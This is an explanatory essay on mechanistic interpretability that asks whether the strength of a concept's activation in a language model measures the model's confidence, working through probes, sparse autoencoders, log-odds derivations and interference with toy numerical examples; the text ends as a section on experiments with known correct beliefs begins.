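# Does the Strength of a Feature's Activation Show How Certain a Model Is?

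## Activation strength and the meanings of confidence

Artificial neural networks represent whatever they process as lists of numbers. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new list of numbers for that token, called an activation vector, which usually has thousands of entries. The vector is a point in a space with one dimension for each entry. The model uses the final layer's vector to compute a probability for every token that might come next.

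Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies what activation vectors encode, have found that many concepts, such as sadness, grammatical gender and the Golden Gate Bridge, correspond to particular directions in the space of these vectors. A concept's activation strength is a single number that measures how far an activation vector extends along the concept's direction. For example, a direction for deception might yield a strength of 0.5 on one sentence and 6 on another. This could reflect a difference in certainty, with a faint suspicion of deception in the first case and near conviction in the second. If so, anyone who can measure activation strength can measure a model's degrees of belief. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) lists monitoring a network for particular features as one use of this kind of research, and whoever sets the alarm threshold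 on such a monitor has to decide what activation strength measures.

### Three ways to obtain the number

The simplest method for finding a concept's direction uses two sets of texts, one where the concept applies and one where it does not. Researchers average the activation vectors in each set, then subtract the "absent" average from the "present" one to get the direction **d**. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) builds directions for validity and plausibility this way. It sorts the examples by the labels the model predicted, right or wrong, because it studies what the model treats as valid. The strength is the dot product of an activation vector **x** with **d**, calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results.

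Suppose a toy network has activation vectors of two numbers. The vectors average (4, 5) for texts about heat and (1, 1) for other texts. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives a heat direction of (0.6, 0.8) with length one. A new sentence with the activation vector (2, 1) has a strength of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 along that direction.

In practice, the averages also reflect things other than the concept. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions to get a direction for each one. Features of the text unrelated to emotion still affected the readings, so they also removed from each direction the main patterns of variation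 in activations on emotionally neutral text.

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples. Training finds a list of weights **w** and an offset *b*, and the probe's score for an activation vector **x** is **w** · **x** + *b*. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), maps that score to a number between 0 and 1. With weights (1, 0.5) and offset −1.5, the sentence above scores 2 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 1.0, which the sigmoid turns into 0.73. This is in a sense a probability, but it comes from the researcher's probe, which estimates a label from the activation vector. The later layers of the network may use the same vector quite differently.

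The direction that best detects a concept can also differ from the direction the network uses to encode it. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), a study of image-recognition networks, models an activation as the sum of a signal, which carries the concept, and a distractor, which does not. A good detector tilts away from the distractor, so its direction differs from the signal's.

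The third tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), is a second network trained without labels to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a very large dictionary of directions. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 features were active per token. Each feature computes ReLU(**w** · **x** + *b*), where ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The rebuilt vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant. An SAE could shrink a feature's activation and lengthen its direction without changing the rebuilt vector, so Templeton and colleagues multiply the activation by the direction's length before reporting it. With **w** = (1, 1), *b* = −2 and a direction of length 1.5, the reported activation for the toy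 sentence is (2 + 1 − 2) × 1.5 = 1.5.

The table shows what happens to each reading when every entry of the activation vector falls by half.

| Method | Formula | Strength for (2, 1) | Strength for (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | **d** · **x** | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Linear probe | **w** · **x** + *b* | 1.0 (sigmoid 0.73) | −0.25 (sigmoid 0.44) |
| SAE feature | ReLU(**w** · **x** + *b*) × direction length | 1.5 | 0 |

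Halving the activation vector halves the dot product, but generally not the probe's logit or the SAE feature's activation. Zero also means something different for each measure. A dot product of zero means the vector is at right angles to the direction, a logit of zero means the probe gives an even chance, and an SAE activation of zero means the feature is inactive. Anyone who claims that "strength is confidence" therefore needs to specify which measure of strength they mean.

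### What "intensity" means in the linear representation hypothesis

All three methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. It grew out of early word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". In the usual formulation, from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), each feature has a direction and takes a value on each input, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its value.

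In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) found 612 papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. They complain that few treat it as a hypothesis that could fail. The strong version, that all features are linear directions, has counterexamples, while the weak version, that some features are, is hard to refute. Results also depend heavily on which concept is probed. In a network trained on the board game Othello, probes for black versus white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" versus "your piece" reached 99%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

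Even where the hypothesis holds, it doesn't settle what the size of an activation means. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) starts from what it calls the standard definition, which requires only that a flat boundary separate the positive examples from the negative ones. Under that definition, an example's distance beyond the boundary need not mean anything. The paper's own stricter definition requires that a linear readout recover each feature with small error on every input. For a yes-or-no concept, any variation among the positive cases then counts as a kind of error.

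Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, tied the size of a feature's vector to the feature's intensity in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) had shown that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. Olah replied that the important part had always been that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, not that they are one-dimensional. This requires that features occurring together add their vectors ("Composition as Addition") and that a feature becomes more or less intense as its vector grows or shrinks ("Intensity as Scaling"). Each point on the circle of days then lies on a ray from zero, and moving along that ray changes only the intensity, so the meaning can change only if the angle does.

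Olah did not define intensity in terms of probability, and offered the whole scheme tentatively. A half-length "Tuesday" could be a Tuesday mentioned in passing, or a date that is probably a Tuesday. If a model represented an even split between two days by averaging their vectors, the length of the average would depend on which days they were, even though the doubt would be equally great. With seven days evenly spaced around a circle, the average of Tuesday and Friday, which are almost opposite, has about 0.22 of the full length, while the average of Tuesday and Wednesday, which are neighbours, has about 0.90.

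### The claim that strength is confidence

The idea that a stronger activation means greater confidence is old and mostly informal. Oursland (2024), in *Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics*, traces it to the threshold neuron of McCulloch and Pitts (1943) and Rosenblatt's perceptron of the late 1950s, and objects that after decades of use there is still no agreed definition of an "intensity" feature. The objection is fair, though Oursland's own experiments use a small network for handwritten digits and provide little evidence about language models. Some recent papers state the idea explicitly. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs* takes a larger signal value to suggest greater confidence that the input belongs to the concept. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) has a section headed "Sign encodes content, magnitude encodes confidence", though it is about individual entries of the activation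 vector, not concept directions.

The precise claim is that activation strength tracks concept confidence, the probability that the model in effect assigns to a concept applying to its input. Strengths can exceed one, so they cannot be probabilities. A natural alternative is to treat them as log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, a probability of 0.9 has 2.2, and a probability of 0.99 has 4.6. Independent pieces of evidence add on this scale, which suits a system that works by adding vectors, but strength equals log-odds only under particular conditions. In a looser version of the claim, any fixed conversion from strengths to probabilities would do if the probabilities were calibrated, meaning that the concept is present in 80% of the cases assigned a probability of 80%.

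Researchers who study SAE features usually measure something more modest, called specificity, which is how often the concept is present when the feature is active at a given strength. (Statisticians would call this precision, and medical testing uses "specificity" for something else.) Sensitivity is how often the feature is active when the concept is present, and it can be low even for well-known features. In Anthropic's tests, a feature for brain science did not activate anywhere in a passage on how nerve fibres fail to grow through scar tissue, though a Claude model had rated the passage ten out of ten for relevance to neuroscience. An activation strength of zero therefore doesn't show that the model has ruled the concept out.

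Specificity does tend to rise with strength, and this is the observation that most invites talk of confidence. Templeton and colleagues saw it in Claude 3 Sonnet, where weaker activations matched the proposed concept less well, and they gave five possible reasons:

1. The model may use activation strength to represent its confidence that the concept is present.
2. The feature may respond most to central examples and weakly to related ideas, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature seems to respond faintly to other San Francisco landmarks.
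3. The SAE may have failed to separate neighbouring features cleanly.
4. Other active features may cause interference, a spurious reading that arises because their directions are not quite at right angles to this one.
5. The researchers' description of the feature may be slightly wrong, with the error showing most at low strengths.

Confidence is one of five possible explanations for the downward slope, and the other four would produce the same slope in a model that had no uncertainty. For example, a model may be certain that a page is about Alcatraz, the prison island, and the bridge feature may still activate weakly because Alcatraz is a famous sight in the same bay. Someone who read that weak activation as "a 10% chance that this is about the bridge" would be attributing uncertainty to the model that it doesn't have.

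More generally, a strength can be excellent evidence for the researcher that a concept is present without being the model's own estimate of anything. A doctor is surer of an infection when a thermometer reads 40 °C than when it reads 37.5 °C, and with enough patient records could convert temperatures into well-calibrated probabilities of infection, but the thermometer still measures temperature. To show that a strength is the model's estimate, a researcher would have to find that later parts of the network use it as a probability, or build a case in which the right degree of belief is known and see whether the strength matches it.

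### Degree, concept confidence, salience and influence

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe what activation strength might measure instead. For gradable properties such as weight, loudness or redness, they hold that strength will correlate with how much of the property is present. For entities and for properties that do not come in degrees, they interpret it as strength of representation, meaning how far the input provides evidence for the entity or property, or makes it salient, for predicting the next token. A strong "Matterhorn" activation would therefore indicate strong evidence for the Matterhorn or high salience, since the Matterhorn does not come in degrees.

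This account improves on reading every activation value as certainty, but it conflates evidence with salience. If a text mentions the Matterhorn once, unmistakably, and then moves on, the evidence for the mention is strong even though the mountain may matter little to the text. Properties that come in degrees also leave room for doubt, since one can be unsure how loud a noise was.

The sentences "the soup is slightly warm" and "the soup may be hot" can help distinguish degree from confidence. The first expresses certainty about a small amount of heat, while the second expresses the possibility of a large amount. If activation strength along a heat direction tracks degree, the first sentence should produce a weak activation. If it tracks confidence that the soup has any warmth at all, the first should produce a strong activation, stronger than the second. But if it tracks confidence that the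 soup is hot in the strict sense, the second should produce the stronger activation, because slightly warm soup is not hot. Any test of whether activation strength tracks confidence therefore has to specify the exact proposition beforehand.

The degree reading's prediction for "the soup may be hot" is less clear, since the sentence leaves open how hot the soup is. A network with only one number available might store an average. Soup that is certainly 10 degrees above room temperature would then get the same strength as soup with a one-in-five chance of being 50 degrees above it and otherwise being at room temperature. Activation strength may therefore combine degree and confidence, with neither recoverable from it alone.

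For some features, activation strength represents a quantity rather than confidence. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes features that encode the presence of something from features that encode a value. For example, a feature might store the cosine of an angle that represents a month's position in the yearly cycle. A smaller number would then indicate a different month, not weaker belief in the same month.

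A concept's salience depends on the surrounding text. In the middle of a long account of a divorce, "the soup is slightly warm" describes the same amount of heat with the same certainty as it would elsewhere, but the heat is hardly relevant to what comes next. When someone says "the soup may be hot" to a child reaching for the bowl, the heat is the whole point, even though it is uncertain. A measure can include salience without anyone intending it. For the sensitivity tests described above, Nicholas Turner and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude to rate from 0 to 10 how relevant a concept was to a passage, considering how often the text mentioned it and how central it was, so a passage that undoubtedly contained the concept could still score a 2.

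A feature's influence on the output depends on how later layers use its activation. After "The soup may be hot, so let it", the likely next word is "cool", and removing the heat component should change the prediction substantially. After "'The soup may be hot,' said the wait", the next token is almost certainly "er", and heat contributes almost nothing, however strong it is. Templeton and colleagues remark that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour. That is a reason to care about strong activations, but a strong activation can have large effects without representing a high probability.

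The emotion study shows how hard the readings are to separate in real data. Sofroniew and colleagues say their emotion directions activate according to an emotion's relevance to the present context and the upcoming text, which is salience. They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who had taken Tylenol, a common painkiller, for back pain, and varied only the number of milligrams. According to Anthropic's summary, the "afraid" direction activated more strongly and "calm" less strongly as the dose rose towards life-threatening levels. This could reflect degree, because a larger overdose is more frightening, but a larger dose also makes it more probable that the user is in danger at all, and more urgent that the reply deal with it. The experiment shows, as intended, that the directions respond to the meaning of the number and not merely to the wording. It cannot be used to separate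 degree from confidence or salience, because all three rise with the dose.

### Confidence in the output

Output confidence is a separate kind of confidence that measures how concentrated a model's probabilities are over the possible next tokens or answers. A model can be certain that a passage is about great heat and still divide its probability evenly between "scalding", "boiling" and "piping". It can also be sure of the next word when the underlying fact is unknown. For example, "cold" is very likely to follow "She could not tell whether the soup was hot or", even though the sentence doesn't establish the soup's temperature.

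Models can also express confidence in words, for instance by rating an answer at 90%. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds that such ratings reflect more than the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. The study looked for directions that separate high-confidence from low-confidence trials, then used steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. Steering towards high confidence raised the stated ratings, and steering towards low confidence lowered them. The concept here is confidence itself, which comes in degrees, so on Beckmann and Queloz's account greater strength along this direction would mean more confidence. This doesn't support reading other directions as measures of confidence, since a model can be completely certain that the soup is lukewarm while its activation for heat is weak.

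## When theory predicts that strength equals log-odds

The link between activation strength and log-odds is firmest for output confidence. At the last step of a language model, the log-odds between any two candidate tokens exactly equal the activation's strength along a particular direction. A similar formula holds for a concept at any layer if the activations with and without the concept follow bell curves of the same shape. Both results depend on conditions that real activations may not meet.

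### The last layer

A language model stores a vector **u** for every token in its vocabulary, with as many entries as the activation vector **x**. To predict the next token, it takes the dot product of **x** with each token's vector, exponentiates the results, and divides by their total so that the probabilities sum to one. (Most models first rescale **x** to a standard length, and **x** here means the rescaled vector.) This operation is called the softmax. For a token *a*,

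P(*a*) = exp(**x** · **u**(*a*)) / Z

where Z is the total over all tokens. Z is the same for every token, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another:

log [P(*a*) / P(*b*)] = **x** · (**u**(*a*) − **u**(*b*))

The right-hand side is the strength of **x** along the direction from one token's vector to the other's. For the toy activation vector (2, 1), if "hot" has the token vector (1, 0.5) and "cold" has (0.5, −0.5), the difference is (0.5, 1) and the strength along it is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2. The model therefore makes "hot" e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as "cold". If the two words share 10% of the total probability, "hot" gets 8.8% and "cold" gets 1.2%.

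This follows from arithmetic, so it is as true of an untrained network as of a good one, and it doesn't make the probabilities calibrated. It also means that averaging two activation vectors averages their log-odds rather than their probabilities, so the result can show less doubt than the average probability would. If "hot" has a 99% chance against "cold" in one context and a 50% chance in another, the log-odds are 4.6 and 0. The halfway vector gives 2.3, or 91%, while the average of the two probabilities is about 75%.

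Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, demonstrate the effect with a model that matches captions to images. The model gives a picture of a black-and-white dog a much higher probability at the midpoint between its vectors for "a black dog" and "a white dog" than at either vector. Images that fit both captions are more probable at the midpoint, so it does not represent an even chance of a black dog or a white dog.

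### From tokens to concepts

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, extend the result from tokens to concepts with two values, such as male and female. They use pairs of words that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", and they make two assumptions. The output word must settle the concept's value, so that "queen" always counts as female. The differences **u**(queen) − **u**(king), **u**(woman) − **u**(man) and so on must also all point the same way, though their lengths may vary. If **g** is the shared direction, then for each pair

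log-odds of the female word, given that the next word is one of the pair = α (**x** · **g**)

where α is a positive number that depends on the pair. This follows at once from the formula for two tokens, because the difference between the pair's vectors is α times **g**.

Converting a strength into a probability requires knowing α. At a strength of 2, the female word has a probability of 88% in a pair with α = 1 and 95% in a pair with α = 1.5. There is a single probability for "female" only if every pair gives the same probability. Park, Nief and colleagues define a class of distributions for which this holds, in which the choice between male and female is independent of the choice between, say, parent and monarch. Whether a real model's predictions come close to this has to be tested, and the answer may well vary by concept.

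Even when the theorem applies, the probability is about the next word, not the text so far. After "The opposite of hot is", a model should strongly prefer "cold" to "hot", though the text is clearly about heat. The strength along the hot-versus-cold direction then measures output confidence correctly but can't be used to measure concept confidence.

Researchers can confuse these two in practice. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, argue that directions found for concepts such as correctness, safety and social bias in question answering really follow the probability that the model gives to each answer. They trained probes to tell correct answers from wrong ones, some on pairs where the model preferred the correct answer and others on pairs where it preferred the wrong one. The labels were right in both cases. In all twelve combinations of model and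 task, the first kind of probe beat a baseline that picks the answer with the highest average log-probability, and the second kind fell below it on the same test questions. Probes trained only on pairs of wrong answers, to pick out the one the model preferred, still selected correct answers on new questions.

This is good evidence that much of the strength of a direction labelled "correct" can come from output confidence. It is weaker evidence about concepts in general, because in a quiz the probability of an answer and the belief that the answer is correct are nearly the same thing.

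The exact result also holds only at the last layer. Most research on features concerns middle layers, and later layers transform the vector before the model compares it with the token vectors. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues that the softmax objective and gradient descent, the usual training method, together lead models to represent concepts linearly. That would help to explain why concepts have directions, but a concept can have a direction without the distance along it being a log-odds.

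### Two bell curves

The other derivation makes no reference to the model's output. Let *z* be the activation strength for a concept. Suppose that *z* follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean *m*₁ on texts where the concept is present and mean *m*₀ on texts where it is absent, and that both curves have variance *v*. By Bayes' rule,

log-odds of presence = prior log-odds + log [p(*z* | present) / p(*z* | absent)]

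The prior log-odds express how common the concept is before anyone looks at *z*. The other term is the log-likelihood ratio, which compares how probable this strength is with and without the concept. The height of a Gaussian curve at *z* is proportional to exp(−(*z* − *m*)² / 2*v*), so the ratio's logarithm is

[(*z* − *m*₀)² − (*z* − *m*₁)²] / 2*v*

Expanding the squares produces *z*² twice with opposite signs. The two cancel, and a straight line remains:

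(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *v* × [*z* − (*m*₁ + *m*₀) / 2]

With means of 2 and 0 and a variance of 1, this comes to 2*z* − 2, so the log-odds are 2*z* − 2 plus the prior log-odds. The table gives the resulting probabilities for three priors.

| Strength *z* | 2*z* − 2 | Prior 50% | Prior 10% | Prior 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 45% | 7% |
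| 3 | 4 | 98% | 86% | 36% |
| 5 | 8 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 97% |

With a prior of 1%, the concept is improbable at a strength of 2, even though that is the average strength for texts that contain it. A text with the concept is about 7.4 times as likely to have a strength near 2 as a text without it, but there are 99 times as many texts without it. Among texts with a strength near 2, those without the concept therefore outnumber those with it by more than thirteen to one. At a strength of 5, the likelihood ratio is nearly 3,000, which is high enough to make the concept probable despite the low prior.

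The same reasoning works for whole activation vectors. If the vectors **x** form two Gaussian clouds with means **m**₁ and **m**₀ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the entries vary and how they vary together, the log-odds are **w** · **x** plus a constant, with **w** = Σ⁻¹(**m**₁ − **m**₀). *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how language models represent true and false statements, proves that logistic regression, the usual method for training a linear probe, finds the direction of **w** for such data. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out that no other score can separate the two classes better here. With plenty of data and no penalty on large weights, logistic regression also finds the right slope and offset, so of the common measures of strength, a probe's logit is the one there is most reason to treat as a log-odds.

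The agreement can be close on real activations too. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) computed both directions for its datasets and used each as the reference for judging other probes. The two sets of scores correlated above 0.99 in all eight conditions. According to the paper, though, the mismatch should be larger on tasks where the classes overlap more, which are the tasks with the most uncertainty.

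The derivation gives the probability that an ideal observer who knew both curves and the prior would assign after seeing *z*. This makes strength good evidence for the researcher, as with the thermometer and the infection. It would be the model's own probability only if later layers used *z* as this observer does, with the right slope and prior.

### Scale, base rates and unequal spread

The slope of the line depends on how far apart the curves are and how wide they are. If the variance is 4 instead of 1, with the same means, the log-likelihood ratio becomes 0.5*z* − 0.5. At even prior odds, a strength of 2 then corresponds to a probability of 62% instead of 88%. Two features with the same strength on the same token can therefore correspond to quite different probabilities, and we can't tell from the strengths alone which feature has the higher one.

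The scale of activations in some parts of a network is arbitrary. The attention mechanism, for example, compares a "query" vector from one token with "key" vectors from others by taking dot products. Multiplying every query by 10 and dividing every key by 10 would leave the model's behavior unchanged, but every strength measured on a query would be ten times as large. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that a quantity that changes under such a rewriting is a property of how the model is written down, not of the model itself. They also note that the usual versions of the linear representation hypothesis don't provide an absolute scale. Park, Choe and Veitch show that activations at the last layer can similarly be transformed without changing any prediction, as long as the token vectors are adjusted to compensate. This leaves the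 log-odds between two tokens unchanged but generally changes the activation's dot product with a direction of length one.

Base rates cause a different problem. A researcher who collects 500 deceptive texts and 500 honest ones has set the prior at 50% by hand. *Moments and Root-Mean-Square Error of the Bayesian MMSE Estimator of Classification Error* (2013), a statistical study of the equal-covariance model, has to take the base rates as known, because its samples cannot reveal them. If 1% of texts are deceptive where the probe is put to use, every log-odds from the balanced set is too high by 4.6. Someone who knows the new rate can recalibrate the probe by subtracting that amount. (Steering has the reverse effect in the formula: adding a constant to *z* acts like a rise in the prior log-odds.)

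This correction assumes that the two curves stay the same when the base rate changes, but they may not. A good language model takes the kind of text into account, and might produce lower strengths for deception in a cookbook than in a spy novel even when the sentence is the same. Its strengths would then already include some of the prior, and subtracting 4.6 would count that part twice. Researchers can check for this by measuring the curves separately in each setting.

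Unequal variances do more damage, because the *z*² terms no longer cancel. Suppose the concept's curve has mean 2 and variance 1, but the curve for texts without it has mean 0 and variance 4. This is plausible, since "texts without the concept" covers nearly everything and could well be more varied. The log-likelihood ratio is now

−0.375*z*² + 2*z* − 1.31

which rises to a peak at *z* ≈ 2.7 and then falls. At even prior odds the concept has a probability of 77% at a strength of 2, 80% at the peak, and 34% at a strength of 5. Beyond the peak, a stronger activation is evidence against the concept, because the wider curve produces more of the extreme values. Real activations need not be Gaussian at all, and the shape of the tails, where data are scarcest, decides what the strongest activations mean.

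### Interference

A reading on one concept direction also picks up other concepts that are active at the same time. If an activation vector is a sum of directions **d**ᵢ of length one, each multiplied by its own value *a*ᵢ, then the dot product with direction **d**ⱼ is

*a*ⱼ + sum over all other concepts *i* of *a*ᵢ (**d**ᵢ · **d**ⱼ)

Only the first term concerns concept *j*. The rest is interference, which vanishes only if the other active directions are at right angles to **d**ⱼ or their contributions happen to cancel out.

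Suppose a restaurant review never mentions temperature, so its value for heat is 0. Spicy food is active with a value of 6, anger with 4 and summer with 2, and their directions have dot products of 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1 with the heat direction. The heat reading is then 6 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.15 + 2 × 0.1 = 2.0, which comes entirely from the other three concepts. Under the two-curve formula with even prior odds, this reading would count as an 88% chance of heat.

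*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives a simple bound on interference. If *k* features are active, none has a value above 1, and no two directions have a dot product above μ in size, the error is less than *k*μ. With μ = 0.01 and 300 active features, which is about the highest average per token among the autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, the bound is 3, or three times the largest value a feature can take. If the dot products were all 0.01 in size with random signs, they would mostly cancel and leave a typical error of about 0.17. However, the signs are unlikely to be random for concepts that occur together in text. For example, spicy food, anger and summer all raise the reading for heat, so their effects add up instead of cancelling.

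When interference does behave like random noise, it flattens the line instead of shifting it. Adding noise of variance 1 to both curves in the example doubles their variance and turns 2*z* − 2 into *z* − 1, so a strength of 2 now indicates a probability of 73%. This noise could differ between a short, plain sentence and a dense one, in which case no single conversion from strength to probability would suit both.

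### Reading directions and writing directions

Reading a feature along a different direction from the one used to write it can remove interference. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two features, "cat" and "happy". Suppose the network writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), which are far from perpendicular. A text with a cat value of 1 and a happy value of 5 has the activation vector (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, 4). Its dot product with the cat direction is 4, of which 3 comes from "happy". Its dot product with (1, −0.75) is 4 − 3 = 1, the correct cat value, because (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with the cat direction and 0 with the happy direction.

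A text with a cat value of 3 and no happiness has the activation vector (3, 0). Its dot product with the cat direction is 3, less than the 4 for the text with the smaller cat value, so ranking the two texts by strength reverses their order by cat value. No fixed conversion from strength to probability can correct this, because any conversion that rises with strength would keep the wrong order.

The signal-and-distractor model, which comes from brain imaging, describes the same situation for a single concept. An activation is α**s** + β**q**, where **s** is the signal direction and **q** is the distractor. A good reading direction has a dot product of 1 with **s** and 0 with **q**, and it equals **s** only in special cases. In the Gaussian derivation, the difference of means **m**₁ − **m**₀ is the writing direction, and multiplying it by Σ⁻¹ tilts it away from the distractors to give the reading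 direction. The reading and writing directions coincide if the activations vary equally and independently in all directions, which they rarely do. So even when every Gaussian assumption holds, a plain dot product with the difference of means is not generally a log-odds.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, measured the gap in image classifiers. They added concepts to images, such as timestamps printed on photographs of skin lesions, and compared each image with and without the concept to observe the true writing direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the difference of means was closer to the true direction, but the weights of a trained classifier separated the images better.

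In a toy example, they also stretched the axis that carried the signal by a factor of 1,000 and proved that the logistic regression weight on that axis shrinks by the same factor, so the activation becomes a thousand times stronger while the logit stays the same. Yao and colleagues point out more generally that a writing direction and a probe transform in opposite ways under a change of coordinates, so they are different kinds of object even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers.

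Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation, in which features are written as the usual sum of directions, from linear accessibility, in which a dot product can read each value back with small error. They prove that representation needs far fewer dimensions. If at most *k* of *m* features are active at once, a nonlinear method can recover the values from a number of dimensions that grows in proportion to *k* log(*m*/*k*). Dot products need a number that grows roughly with the square of *k*, so doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the requirement instead of roughly doubling it.

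A network could therefore store a feature's value in a form that later layers can extract over several steps but that no single dot product can recover correctly. Garg and colleagues also construct examples in which a feature's reading and writing directions are almost at right angles, though this is impossible if both vectors must have a length near one. We don't know how much real language models use either possibility. A weak reading along a concept's direction may therefore reflect a poor choice of readout rather than low confidence.

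### Activations as mixtures of log-probabilities

Recent work tries to derive the link between activations and beliefs from training itself. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, imagine that hidden concepts generate all text. Each concept takes one of a few values, and together they influence both the text so far and the next token. A model that predicts the next token perfectly must then act as if it weighed each possible combination of concepts by its probability given the text. Liu, Gong and colleagues set this ideal prediction equal to the softmax formula and solve for the activation vector. Under certain conditions, the result is

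**x** ≈ **A** × (list of log-probabilities of the concept combinations, given the text) + **b**

where **A** is a fixed matrix and **b** a fixed vector. If this is right, the final-layer vector of a well-trained model is a blend of logarithms of beliefs, and two texts that differ in only one two-valued concept should differ along a single direction. This is the closest that theory has come to the claim that strength is confidence, and it concerns the probabilities of concepts where the softmax derivation concerned only those of words.

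The proof applies only under narrow conditions. Its approximation becomes accurate as the text and the next token together leave almost no doubt about the concepts. It also requires that the next tokens used in the proof make little difference to the concepts' probabilities. Together, these conditions come close to requiring that the text alone settles the concepts. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, explicitly requires the uncertainty about the concepts given the text to be close to zero. The proof therefore does not cover a sentence such as "the soup may be hot", where the concept is in real doubt and a measure of confidence would be more useful than in the cases it does cover, where the model is nearly sure. The formula might still hold for such sentences, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

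The matrix **A** is a further obstacle because it makes the strength along an arbitrary direction a sum of contributions from many concepts. Recovering the log-probability of one concept means separating those contributions. Liu, Gao and colleagues call this problem ill-posed, because many different sets of log-probabilities produce the same activations, especially when there are more concepts than dimensions. They make it tractable by assuming that few concepts are active in any one text.

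Their analysis also shows that sparse autoencoders match the theory poorly. An autoencoder feature at zero is inactive, whereas a log-probability of zero means certainty, since log 1 = 0. Log-probabilities are more negative the less probable a concept is, but autoencoder features are never negative, so they would need at least an offset to be read as log-probabilities.

The experiments so far test the directions more than the magnitudes. For each of 27 concepts, Liu, Gong and colleagues trained a probe and computed a direction from pairs of words that differ only in that concept. Each probe matched its own concept's direction and mostly did not match the others, as the theory predicts. But the researchers scaled all the vectors to a standard length first, so the result would be the same whether or not the distances along those directions were log-probabilities.

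In a second test, which did involve magnitudes, the researchers exponentiated the activations of autoencoder features and correlated them with concept probabilities. Even with the best-matching feature for each concept, the average correlation was below 0.8 for all four kinds of autoencoder. The probabilities came from the researchers' own probes, so a higher correlation would have shown that the features and probes agreed, not that either matched the model's own certainty.

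### Why a record of degree fits the same line

Even if the log-odds of a concept rose in a straight line with activation strength across a large and varied set of texts, the model could still be storing only the concept's degree, without ever being uncertain.

Suppose a network's heat direction records the temperature of a soup without error, at one unit for every 20 °C above room temperature. Soups from hot recipes average 40 °C above room temperature, and soups from cold recipes average room temperature. Temperatures in each group follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 20 °C. On the network's scale, the means are 2 and 0 and the variance is 1, so the log-odds that a soup with strength *z* comes from a hot recipe are 2*z* − 2 plus the prior log-odds, the same line as before. A probe trained on recipe labels would give well-calibrated probabilities, and a strength of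 2 would mean an 88% chance of a hot recipe at even prior odds. The strength still measures temperature, and the uncertainty about the recipe arises only because hot and cold recipes can produce soups of the same temperature.

The literature on signals and distractors contains the same ambiguity. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* interprets a larger signal value as greater confidence, but also calls that value "the degree of concept presence". Its equations are compatible with both interpretations. Garg and colleagues favour the degree interpretation more clearly, because they define a feature's value as a function of the text alone. Such a value is not a belief, though it can be recovered more or less accurately.

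To separate the two readings, an experimenter has to change the evidence while keeping the degree fixed. Suppose several independent witnesses each report that a soup is 40 °C above room temperature, and each report is four times as likely if the soup is hot as if it is not. Each new witness then adds log 4 ≈ 1.4 to the log-odds that the soup is hot. Strength should rise in equal steps as witnesses are added if it is log-odds, but stay constant after the first witness if it records the reported temperature. Strength could also rise because repeated mentions make the heat more salient, so the experimenter should check the size of the steps as well as their direction.

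## Experiments in which the correct degree of belief is known

Testing whether a network's activations track certainty requires knowing how certain the network should be. This is rarely possible with ordinary text, because nobody can calculate, for example, the correct probability that a given sentence is deceptive. Some researchers therefore train networks on artificial sequences generated by a process they designed, so that they can use Bayes' rule to calculate the correct belief after every token.

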